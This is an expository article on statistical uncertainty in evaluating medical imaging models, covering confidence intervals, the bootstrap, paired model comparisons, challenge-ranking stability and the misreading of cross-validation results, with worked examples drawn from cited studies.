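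For a mean Dice score, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores between patients. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, calculated it for two tasks, using nnU-Net, software that adapts a U-Net to each dataset automatically:

| Structure outlined | Test patients | Mean Dice | Standard deviation between patients | 95% margin |
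|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the hippocampus | 110 | 0.897 | 0.028 | ±0.005 |
| Swelling around a brain tumour | 334 | 0.803 | 0.119 | ±0.013 |

The margin for the tumours is more than twice as large, despite three times as many patients, because their scores vary much more. With very few patients, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so researchers replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. For 10 patients, that number is 2.26.

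El Jurdi and colleagues estimate that a segmentation study needs 100 to 200 patients for a confidence interval with a total width of 0.01 when the standard deviation is about 0.03, and more than 1,000 for harder tasks. A classifier with 90% accuracy needs about 10,000. They explain the difference by saying that a classified image provides one bit of information, right or wrong, while an outlined image provides one for every point. This explanation is loose, because neighbouring points tend to be wrong together. For a given number of patients, the width of the interval in the formula depends only on how much scores vary between patients. At 90% accuracy, scores of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3, far above the 0.119 for the tumours.

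Actual test sets are much smaller. In 133 papers on 3D segmentation published in three journals in 2022, El Jurdi and colleagues found a median test set size of 25. For a task as variable as brain tumour segmentation, 25 patients give a margin of about ±0.05.

### The percentile bootstrap

Some measures, such as the median Dice score, have no simple formula for the standard error. The percentile bootstrap works for most of them:

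1. Record the model's score for each of the n test patients.
2. Draw n of these scores at random, returning each one before drawing the next.
3. Calculate the mean, or whatever measure the paper reports, from the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and sort the results.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For an AUC, the researchers draw each patient together with that patient's predicted risk and outcome. On the hippocampus scans, 15,000 repetitions gave an interval from 0.0053 below the mean to 0.0051 above it, almost the same as the interval from the formula. The calculation took about half a second on a laptop.

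Riley and Collins also use the bootstrap to check the stability of predictions, but they develop a new model from each bootstrap sample. Here the model stays fixed, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test patients.

### Several images from one patient

Both the formulas and the ordinary bootstrap assume that the test cases are independent. If 500 images come from 100 patients, five from each, a model that fails on one image of a patient is likely to fail on the others too. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two images of the same patient, and m the number of images per patient. Averaging m independent images would divide the variance by m, but the correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of images is therefore

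n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 167

With an effective sample size of 167 images, the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% is 4.6 percentage points instead of 2.6. Adding more images of the same patients reduces it only slightly. With a within-patient correlation of 0.5, even thousands of images from 100 patients are equivalent to at most 200 independent images.

When a test set has several images per patient, researchers can draw patients instead of images in the bootstrap and include all the images of each patient drawn. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) does this for 12 test scans of six patients. With so few patients, the p-value of its significance test would be 2/2⁶, or 0.031, even if the new method did better for all six. Correcting for comparisons with four rival methods raises that to 0.125,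 so no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

*Camyla* (2026), which describes a system for automated research on segmentation, treats every slice of a 3D scan as a separate case, giving it hundreds to thousands of cases per dataset. On one dataset, a gain of 0.016 in Dice score over 251 slices has a p-value of about 0.000000006. Because slices of the same scan resemble each other, this is weaker evidence than the same p-value would be from 251 independent patients. *Camyla* describes testing by slice as standard practice in the field.

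### How often intervals contain the true value

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but it can do so less often when the test set is small or the scores are skewed. Nobody can check this on one real test set, because the true value is unknown, so André and colleagues simulated repeated samples. They used 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each kind of task, giving 456 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, mostly from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated intervals by several methods. For each method, they measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value.

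The methods differed most on tiny test sets. With 10 cases, the typical coverage was:

| Measure | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | Student's t formula | 92.5% |
| Mean Dice | Three bootstrap methods | 88–89% |
| Accuracy | Wilson | About 95% |
| Accuracy | Percentile bootstrap | 91% |
| Accuracy | BCa bootstrap | 88% |

The advantage of the formulas had mostly disappeared by 50 cases for the mean Dice score and by 25 for accuracy. Even with good coverage, the intervals from such small test sets are too wide to be useful. With 10 cases, they were typically about 0.2 wide for segmentation and 0.5 for classification.

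The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable method overall. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentile interval around the measured score, usually had the worst coverage because its intervals were slightly off-centre. The Hoeffding interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for any score between 0 and 1, but it was typically more than three times as wide as the others.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap often had the best coverage for a mean, but it failed badly for medians, where coverage fell as the test set grew. The method adjusts the 2.5% cut-offs to correct for skew, which it estimates by leaving out each patient in turn and recalculating the measure. Each omission gives a slightly different mean, but the median of an even number of scores can only change to one of the two middle scores. This makes the estimate of skew very poor, and if the two middle scores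 are equal, the calculation divides zero by zero. Researchers can easily run into this problem because BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used software library.

The number of cases needed also depends on the measure. Coverage of at least 92.5% and an interval no wider than 0.05 typically required:

| Measure | Cases for 92.5% coverage | Cases for a width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 25 | 250 |
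| AUC | 25 | More than 1,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average distance between outlines | 75 | Not comparable (measured in millimetres) |

Distance metrics need more test cases because their values have no upper limit, so a few very bad outlines skew the distribution. Balanced accuracy weights every class equally, even those with only a few patients.

For a confidence interval 0.1 wide, André and colleagues give about 50 test cases for segmentation and 250 for classification. The formulas roughly agree, giving 74 cases for segmentation at the study's median standard deviation of 0.22, and 246 for a classifier with 80% accuracy. These figures are typical, but some tasks need far fewer cases. A quarter of the segmentation combinations reached a width of 0.05 with fewer than 50. A planned study should therefore use the standard deviation expected for its own task.

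Confidence intervals for accuracy failed most often on a set of skin images in which 98% belonged to one class. Several models were about 98% accurate, and with 50 test images, the coverage of the percentile bootstrap was only 57–59% for most of them. André and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, which makes such high accuracy easy to reach, but an accuracy close to 100% is enough to cause it. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of making no errors on 50 images. Every bootstrap sample is then also free of errors, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and excludes the true value. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 runs from 93% to 100% and includes it.

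Rare failures cause the same problem in segmentation. If a model misses the tumour completely in 2% of patients, more than a third of test sets of 50 will contain no such patient. In those test sets, the interval around the mean Dice score will be too narrow and too high. The simulations may understate this risk, because the smoothed distributions contain only the kinds of failure that occurred in the original test sets. The conclusions held when the researchers changed the smoothing method. They did not study test sets with several images per patient.

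### Intervals in papers from 2023

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Of these, 83% claimed to outperform the state of the art, but only one paper gave confidence intervals. More than half reported no measure of variation, and most of those that gave a standard deviation did not explain how they had calculated it.

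To find out how wide the missing intervals would have been, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated each standard deviation from the mean Dice score. Dice scores cannot exceed 1, so they usually vary less when the mean is high. A curve fitted to the results of 19 models in an earlier competition gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 for a mean of 0.80 and 0.08 for a mean of 0.90.

For the 77 papers with enough information, the median confidence interval was 0.03 wide, three times the best method's median lead of 0.01 over the second-best. In 65% of these papers, the second-best method's score was inside the best method's interval.

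The estimate for any single paper may be far off. For the hippocampus model that El Jurdi and colleagues tested, the curve gives a standard deviation almost three times the measured 0.028. The median over 77 papers is more reliable because errors in both directions partly cancel. On data from 56 earlier challenges, the median difference between the reconstructed and actual widths was 0.0024.

These intervals show how precisely the papers measured each model's performance. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that whether one model beats another is a separate question.

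### Two models on the same test images

When researchers test two models on the same images, they can compare the answers image by image. In this example, model A is right about 455 of 500 images (91%) and model B about 450 (90%):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 440 | 15 |
| A wrong | 10 | 35 |

The separate 95% intervals are 88.5% to 93.5% for A and 87.4% to 92.6% for B. They overlap almost completely, but this does not settle the comparison. Each interval allows for the possibility that the test set happened to contain unusually easy or difficult images. Such luck raises or lowers both scores together, so much of it cancels out in the difference between them. The 475 images on which the models are both right or both wrong contribute nothing to A's lead, which comes entirely from the other 25. The standard error of the lead is

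√[25 − (15 − 10)²/500] / 500 = 0.010

The 95% interval for A's 1-point lead therefore runs from −1 to +3 percentage points, so B could be the better model. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7 points, which excludes zero. The separate intervals for the two models would still overlap, at 90.1–91.9% for A and 89.1–90.9% for B, so a reader who relied on the overlap would wrongly call the result a tie.

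Researchers can also calculate the probability that A is really no better than B. This requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible difference was before the test. A flat prior treats every combination of true proportions as equally plausible. With that prior and a 15–10 split, the probability is 16%, the same as the chance of at least 16 heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,000 images, the split would be 120–80 and the probability about 0.2%.

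The 16% is different from a p-value, which is the probability of a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. For the 15–10 split, the p-value is 21%, counting only leads for A.

To compare two models' Dice scores, researchers subtract one model's score from the other's for each patient and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. The more strongly the two models' scores are correlated across patients, the less the differences vary and the easier it is to detect a small average difference.

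Very small and very large test sets can both mislead. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) compared methods of producing CT images on two datasets. With five test patients, the leading methods were statistically indistinguishable, and one common test could not have found a significant difference whatever the results. With 200 cases, even tiny differences became statistically significant, so the paper also reports their size. *Confidence intervals uncovered* suggests borrowing the "superiority margin" from clinical trials, which is the smallest improvement that would matter to patients. A claim that one model beats another would be convincing only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above that margin.

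### How many claimed improvements may be due to chance

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to published claims. It reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that their method was the best, usually by printing its scores in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. The median lead was 0.01 in both groups, and the median test set contained 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

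For each paper, the researchers estimated the probability that the winning method was really no better than the runner-up. They could do this for only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The other papers either had no separate test set, for example because they used only cross-validation, or did not report the numbers needed for the calculation.

For classification, they used the flat prior and the counts of images that only one model got right. For segmentation, the probability is

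T[√n × (μ_B − μ_A) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)]

μ_A and μ_B are the mean Dice scores of the winner and the runner-up, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their scores across patients, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. T(x) is the share of a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom that lies below x.

The probability that a claim that one model beat another was false was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that proving a lead of 0.01 requires a test set at least 8 times the median size for classification and 10 times for segmentation.

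The results depend on how closely the two models agree, which papers rarely report, so the researchers estimated this agreement from other data. For segmentation, they used the median correlation between 19 models in an earlier competition, which was 0.67. With 62 patients, a lead of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.15, the probability of a false claim is 26%. But many papers compare two versions of the same network that differ only in a loss function or a layer, and their scores may be much more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, the probability falls to 5%.

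For classification, they measured the share of images that both models got right, using five architectures on 12 tasks. The median was also 0.67. This share is difficult to transfer to other papers because it depends on accuracy. Two models with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of images. In such cases, the researchers replaced 0.67 with the nearest possible value, here 81%, which means that the models never make an error on the same image. Real models share many errors, as Lockfisch and colleagues found when they retrained networks. For a lead of 1 percentage point at these accuracies, the assumption has a large effect:

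| Images both models get right | Images on which they disagree | Probability of a false claim, 500 images | Images needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (no shared errors) | 19% | 30% | About 5,100 |
| 83% (the study's upper quartile) | 15% | 28% | About 4,100 |
| 88% (the example above) | 5% | 16% | About 1,350 |

The same adjustment applies whenever the two accuracies average more than 83.5%. When the accuracies are below 67%, it has the opposite effect and makes the higher-scoring model's lead look too certain. Christodoulou and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of agreement, but even the upper quartile implies a lot of disagreement between accurate models.

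A typical classification paper, with a lead of 0.01 on 500 images, exceeds the 5% threshold in every row of the table, so the finding that most claims are poorly supported seems sound. The estimate that 58% of papers exceed a probability of 30% is less certain, because assuming more realistic agreement could move many of them below 30%.

Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The flat prior treats a huge improvement as being as plausible as a tiny one, although most new methods differ only slightly from existing ones. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to 100 earlier disagreements split evenly between the models, would raise the 16% in the example to 33%. The calculation also doesn't account for how many methods each paper compared, although the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

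The calculation also ignores variation between random seeds. It compares two trained models, but most papers claim that a new learning procedure is better. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, the standard error of the lead in the 500-image example rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points, and the probability that the new method is no better rises from 16% to 28%. With 4,000 images, that probability is still about 25%, compared with 0.2% when seed variation is ignored.

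### Rankings in challenges

In a challenge, organisers rank models from many teams by their scores on the same hidden test set. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) describes how to check a ranking with the bootstrap. The organisers draw test cases at random with replacement, rank the teams again on the drawn cases, and repeat this about 1,000 times to see how often each team finishes in each place.

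Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, tested how stable the rankings were in 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. The winner's position was stable in only 21% of the tasks when teams were ranked by Dice score, and in 11% when they were ranked by Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the predicted and reference outlines. In one task, 67% of the other teams could have come first if a single test case had been removed, depending on which case it was. Small test sets probably explain much of this instability. Across all the challenges reviewed, which were held up to the end of 2016, the median task had 20 test cases.

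Some later rankings are more reliable. In the *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), on outlining lymph nodes in the chest, the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports on a challenge about macular degeneration, an eye disease. In its first task, the top two teams had clearly separate scores, but the intervals for third to ninth place overlapped substantially. In the second task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly. The best score came almost entirely from predicting that patients would remain stable, which was the most common outcome.

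Combining several tasks can make a ranking depend on tiny differences. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten teams by their average place on three tasks. One task was detecting strokes on 320 scans, and the teams in fifth and sixth place on it had AUCs of 0.688 and 0.684. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin for an AUC of about 0.69 on that test set is ±0.06. If those two teams had swapped places, the team in third place overall would have dropped to fourth.

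*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) argues for reporting a confidence interval for each model's rank as well as its score. A model listed third might have an interval from second to sixth place, which shows readers how uncertain its rank is.

Resampling the test cases does not capture how rankings depend on the organisers' choice of measure and of the expert who draws the reference outlines. Maier-Hein and colleagues found a task in which the team ranked last by the Hausdorff distance came first by a common variant that ignores the largest 5% of gaps between outlines. Four of the tasks from 2015 had reference outlines from more than one expert, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. Switching from one expert to the other changed the ranking in 15% of these comparisons with the Dice score and in 46% with the Hausdorff distance.

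## What cross-validation estimates and how its results are misread

A hospital with records of only 100 patients can hardly spare enough for a useful test set. If it sets aside 20 patients and the model classifies 15 of them correctly, the 95% margin of error on that 75% accuracy is about ±19 percentage points. Cross-validation lets developers test on all 100 patients by training several times, so it is common for small medical datasets. Researchers often mistake the average score for a measurement of one finished model, or the spread of the scores for the average's margin of error.

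### Ways of dividing the patients

K-fold cross-validation has four steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into K folds of equal size, usually five or ten.
2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the others, and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Repeat step 2 until every fold has been the test fold once.
4. Average the scores.

In ten-fold cross-validation with 100 patients, developers train ten models on 90 patients each and test each model on the other 10, so every patient is used for testing exactly once. To prevent leakage, developers have to repeat any preprocessing that learns from the data for each model, using only that model's 90 training patients.

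Repeated cross-validation repeats all four steps with new random folds, so ten repetitions of ten folds take 100 training runs. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each patient a fold, so a dataset of 100 patients takes 100 runs on 99 patients each. Developers can also draw a new random test set for each run instead of using folds. With 50 random splits that each test 20% of the patients, a patient is in the test set ten times on average, but some are in it five times and others 15 times.

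That imbalance adds noise. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact formula for how much a cross-validation score varies. For a given training set size, all the schemes have the same variance from sampling patients and differ only in the noise from dividing those patients into training and test sets. K-fold cross-validation gives every patient equal weight, which removes the largest part of that noise. Repeating it can remove some of the rest, but it can't reduce the variance from having sampled these 100 patients and not others.

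If a team compares 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation and reports the best score, that score is too high on average because the same folds were used to choose the setting. Nested cross-validation adds a second loop to avoid this. The team sets aside an outer fold, runs a separate five-fold cross-validation on the remaining patients to choose a setting, retrains with that setting and tests once on the outer fold, then repeats this for each outer fold. With five outer folds, this takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 training runs instead of 100.

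Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds. The documentation of tidymodels, a collection of statistical software, therefore describes the nested score as a measure of the whole procedure of tuning, selecting and fitting. According to a course page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, nested scores are slightly pessimistic because each model trains on only part of the data.

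### What the average score estimates

After ten-fold cross-validation, developers usually discard the ten models and train a final one on all 100 patients. They have never tested that final model. The ten models' average score could estimate the final model's performance, or the average performance of all the models that the same procedure would produce from different samples of 100 patients.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples better than it estimates the error of the final model. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the predictors and chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. The final model's true error depends on those weights, but the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted predictions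 and the observed outcomes. If the outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed noise, the residuals are independent of the fitted weights once the patients' predictors are known. Cross-validation therefore cannot detect whether chance in the outcomes has produced an unusually good or bad final model.

Bates and colleagues also illustrate this result with two studies, A and B, whose patients have identical predictors but, by chance, different outcomes. Cross-validation on study B would estimate the error of study A's model just as well as cross-validation on study A would.

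The proof does not cover other kinds of model. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the final model's true error. They also found a weak correlation when they used regularisation, which penalises large weights. They did not study deep networks.

The distinction between the final model's true error and the average error over many training samples often makes little difference to a confidence interval. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 methods of calculating intervals on 19 prediction problems with tabular data. Each method's intervals contained the two errors about equally often. However, the two errors can differ substantially for flexible models with many predictors, and a deep network's final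 training run also has its own random seed. If one run in ten fails, as in one of Shkolnikov's set-ups, cross-validation will probably include a failure or two in the average, but it cannot show whether the final run failed.

Some teams deploy the K models from cross-validation as an ensemble instead of training a final model. The cross-validation score does not measure that ensemble's performance either. Every patient was used to train all but one of the ensemble's models, so the team has no unseen patients left to test it on.

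Cross-validation also tends to overestimate the final model's error slightly, because the models it tests are trained on fewer patients. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 people and 1,000 correlated predictors, models trained on all 90 had an average error rate of 25.6%, but ten-fold cross-validation estimated it at 27.5%.

### Why the spread across folds is not an error bar

Papers often report a result such as "0.85 ± 0.03", where 0.03 is the standard deviation of the fold scores. Some readers treat this as the margin of error. Others divide it by the square root of the number of folds to get a standard error, which would be correct if the scores were independent.

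The scores from different cross-validation folds are not independent, because the training sets overlap. If 100 patients are split into ten equal folds, any two training sets of 90 have 80 patients in common. If the 100 patients include a few misleading scans, nearly all the models train on them and nearly all the scores fall together. The scores can then agree closely while their average is far from the true performance.

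The variance of the average score depends on three quantities: the variance of one patient's score (a₁), the covariance between the scores of two patients in the same fold (a₂), and the covariance between those of two patients in different folds (a₃). With n patients,

Var = (1/n) × [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃]

The usual standard error includes only a₁ and leaves out the covariances. Even tiny covariances matter, because each patient's score can covary with every other patient's. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of scores, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as large as the usual formula gives, and the true margin of error is 1.4 times as wide.

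In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 patients and 1,000 independent predictors, the usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. An average correlation of about 0.02 between patients' scores is enough to explain an underestimate of this size.

A better formula cannot recover the missing covariances from the same scores. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula applied to a single run gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of data. Let μ be the true average score. The product of two patients' scores has an expected value of a₃ + μ² if the patients are in different folds and a₂ + μ² if they are in the same fold. The expected value of one patient's squared score is a₁ + μ². To estimate the variance, researchers would have to combine these products using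 the weights in the formula above. Because the weights add up to 1, the combination also contains μ², which they would need to subtract. But their only information about μ² comes from the same products, so subtracting an estimate of it also removes part of the variance.

The theorem does not rule out getting a good estimate from additional training runs or from assumptions about how strongly the scores are correlated, and researchers have tried both.

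### How large the errors are with 100 patients

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the error directly by simulating two groups of people and training a linear classifier that was about 75% accurate. For each sample size, the simulation compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table lists the actual errors beside the margins that a researcher would calculate from the spread of the scores. All figures are in percentage points and cover the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

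| Sample size | Leave-one-out: calculated margin | Leave-one-out: actual error | 50 random splits: calculated margin | 50 random splits: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

With 50 random splits, the calculated margin was only about a quarter of the actual error. The formula divides by the square root of the number of splits, as if each split added new people, so more splits would shrink the margin further.

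O'Connell and Speiser show that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme under certain conditions on the model. In Varoquaux's simulations, however, leave-one-out had larger errors than 50 random splits at every sample size. Both results can hold because random splitting is not a K-fold scheme and the simulated classifier may not have met the conditions. The theory therefore does not justify preferring leave-one-out for every model.

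Experiments with real brain recordings gave errors of at least ±10 points. Varoquaux therefore suggests a rough guide of ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100 and ±6 for 300. Most brain-imaging studies are small enough for these errors to matter. The median sample size was 89 across 642 studies that Varoquaux collected, mainly from published reviews.

Much of the error comes from having only 100 people to test on, and no method of cross-validation can remove it. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 75%, Varoquaux gives this part of the error as ±7 points, which covers the middle 90% of results. The conventional 95% interval is ±8.5 points. The same conversion changes the rough guide of ±10 points to about ±12.

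Errors this large can lead researchers to find an effect that does not exist. Varoquaux used brain scans of one person who looked at pictures of faces and places in 12 sessions, and swapped the labels in every other session so that a classifier should do no better than chance (50%). Varoquaux then tried almost 50 standard pipelines, which varied the type of classifier, the amount of smoothing and the number of selected brain locations. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions, the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who tried all the pipelines on four sessions and published only the best result would have reported 71% accuracy.

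The data come from one person, whose attention may have drifted, and the scans within a session are not independent. Real studies have the same problems, though, and a reviewer would have accepted any of the pipelines.

Published results fit this explanation. In most of the reviews that Varoquaux examined, small studies reported higher accuracy than large ones. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would greater variety among the patients in large studies, because it makes prediction harder. Varoquaux cites an autism study in which combining data from several sites improved predictions, which counts against the second explanation.

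### Estimating the error with more training runs

Bates and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the error of cross-validation by observing how wrong it is on parts of the data. They also call it nested cross-validation, but its inner loop does not tune anything. With ten folds, the steps are:

1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the rest. Record the average error.
2. Train a model on all nine of those folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
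3. Square the difference between the two errors.
4. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from the small size of the fold set aside, which is the variance of its patients' errors divided by the number of patients.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside and with many new random divisions, then average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation:

MSE = mean[(e_in − e_out)²] − mean[s²_out / n_out]

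Here e_in is the error from step 1, e_out is the error from step 2, and s²_out and n_out are the variance and the number of patients from step 4. After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root of the MSE replaces the usual standard error.

The estimate has to be an average over many divisions of the data, because the result from a single division is not useful by itself. Suppose the inner cross-validation gives an error rate of 25% and the model misclassifies four of the ten patients set aside. The squared difference between the two error rates is 0.15², or 0.0225. Subtracting the correction for the small fold, 0.0267, gives −0.0042, which is impossible for a mean squared error.

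In the simulation with 90 people and 1,000 independent predictors, ordinary 90% intervals missed the final model's true error 28% of the time. The nested intervals missed it 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide. They worked less well when Bates and colleagues predicted crime rates from samples of 50 US communities, where they still missed 14% of the time despite being almost three times as wide as the ordinary intervals.

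Ordinary intervals sometimes perform better than in these examples. Bates and colleagues expect them to improve with more patients per predictor and stronger regularisation. In the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the intervals were somewhat too narrow on average but clearly failed only with decision trees. Neither study tested large image networks.

Computing time is the main obstacle for such networks. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions into ten folds. Each division requires one model for each fold left out and one for each pair of folds left out, which is 10 + 45 = 55 models. The total is 11,000 models, about 1,000 times as many as in ordinary cross-validation. A logistic regression on 90 people takes a fraction of a second to fit, so the whole calculation took about ten seconds. At 25 minutes a run, roughly what Zhai and colleagues needed for a network that outlines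 the spleen, 11,000 runs would take 191 days on one GPU, compared with about four hours for ordinary ten-fold cross-validation.

Using fewer divisions takes less computation but makes the method less reliable. For sample sizes up to about 100, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend at least 25 divisions into five folds, which they count as 625 runs. With only three divisions for larger samples, the confidence intervals performed noticeably worse for a small neural network.

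### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

A cheaper approach is to assume how strongly the scores are correlated. Nadeau and Bengio proposed this in 2003 for repeated random splits. If J is the number of test scores and s is their standard deviation, the corrected standard error is

SE = s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of patients in each test set and training set. The ordinary formula has only the 1/J. The added term follows from assuming that the correlation between any two scores equals the share of patients in the test set, which is 0.1 for a 90–10 split. This is a rule of thumb, and the true correlation depends on the model and the data.

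Suppose a team with 100 patients makes 25 random 90–10 splits and gets an average accuracy of 75%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points between splits. The ordinary standard error is 13.7/5, or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±5.7 points. The corrected standard error is 13.7 × √(1/25 + 10/90), or 5.3 points, which gives a margin of ±11 points. This is close to the ±12 points implied by Varoquaux's rough guide.

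Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend this method for samples larger than about 100, with 90% of the data for training and at least 25 splits. With 25 splits, it needs only 25 training runs, or about ten hours for the spleen network. In their benchmark, its intervals contained the true error about as often as they should, but the evidence for neural networks is limited. The benchmark included only one neural network, tested on tables of 5,000 rows, and all the methods tended to do worse when training and tuning were more random.

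Researchers also use the correction to compare two methods. They train both on the same folds, subtract one score from the other on each test fold, and divide the average difference by its corrected standard error to get a t value. A t value above about 2 is usually statistically significant.

Suppose that researchers repeat ten-fold cross-validation ten times and a new method leads by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the 100 differences. The ordinary t value is

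2 / (5 × √(1/100)) = 4

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001. The corrected t value is

2 / (5 × √(1/100 + 1/9)) = 1.15

and the p-value is about 0.25. What looked like overwhelming evidence for the new method is compatible with chance.

The correction also limits how much repetition can raise the t value. If the researchers kept repeating the cross-validation and the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the ordinary t value would grow without limit, but the corrected one would never exceed 1.2 because the 1/9 term does not shrink with more repetitions.

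### Two classifiers built to be equal

Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, tested how much the result of such a comparison depends on the number of folds and repetitions. They wanted two classifiers with no real advantage over each other, so they made both from the same one:

1. Draw a random sample of people and a vector of random numbers, one for each brain measurement.
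2. In every training run, fit a logistic regression.
3. Add the random vector to its weights to make classifier A, and subtract the vector from the weights to make classifier B.
4. Score both on the test fold.
5. After the last fold, test whether the two sets of scores differ significantly.

They repeated this 100 times for each combination of folds (2 to 50) and repetitions (1 to 10), and recorded the positive rate, the share of the 100 comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. The three tasks were to detect Alzheimer's disease in the ADNI dataset, detect autism in ABIDE, and identify the sex of children aged 9 or 10 in ABCD.

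With the ordinary t-test, the positive rate rose with the number of folds and repetitions. In ABCD, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised it by 0.49 on average, and increasing the folds from two to 50 raised it by 0.07. The corrected t-test gave fewer significant results, but its positive rate was still highest with many folds and repetitions.

The positive rate in this design can include both false alarms and correct detections of real differences, so it should not be read as a false alarm rate, which should be 5%. Jafrasteh and colleagues used the same random vector in every fold and repetition of a comparison. If that vector happens to move the weights in a helpful direction, classifier A is more accurate than classifier B on new people as well as in the test folds. The two classifiers are equally accurate only on average over many random vectors.

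Each comparison in ABCD used 1,000 of the 11,725 children, so the researchers could have used the rest to measure how much the two classifiers really differed. They could also have drawn a new random vector for every fold, which would have removed any consistent advantage.

Repeating cross-validation with new divisions of the same 1,000 children inflates the ordinary t value for the difference between A and B, even though the real difference does not grow. If the average difference and the standard deviation of the differences stay the same, ten repetitions multiply the t value by √10, so a t value of 1 becomes 3.2. Averaging over more divisions makes the comparison slightly more precise, but by much less than the increase in t suggests.

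Using more folds or repetitions raises the positive rate partly because it makes a very weak test better at detecting real differences. With two folds and no repetition, the t-test is based on only two differences, and the t value has to exceed 12.7 to be significant, so the test would miss almost any real difference.

The correction did not make the results constant for the same reason. With ten folds, going from one repetition to ten raises the corrected t value by about 32% if the average and standard deviation stay the same, and lowers the threshold for significance from 2.26 to 1.98. A corrected t value of 1.8 would rise to 2.4 and become significant.

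### McNemar's and DeLong's tests on pooled folds

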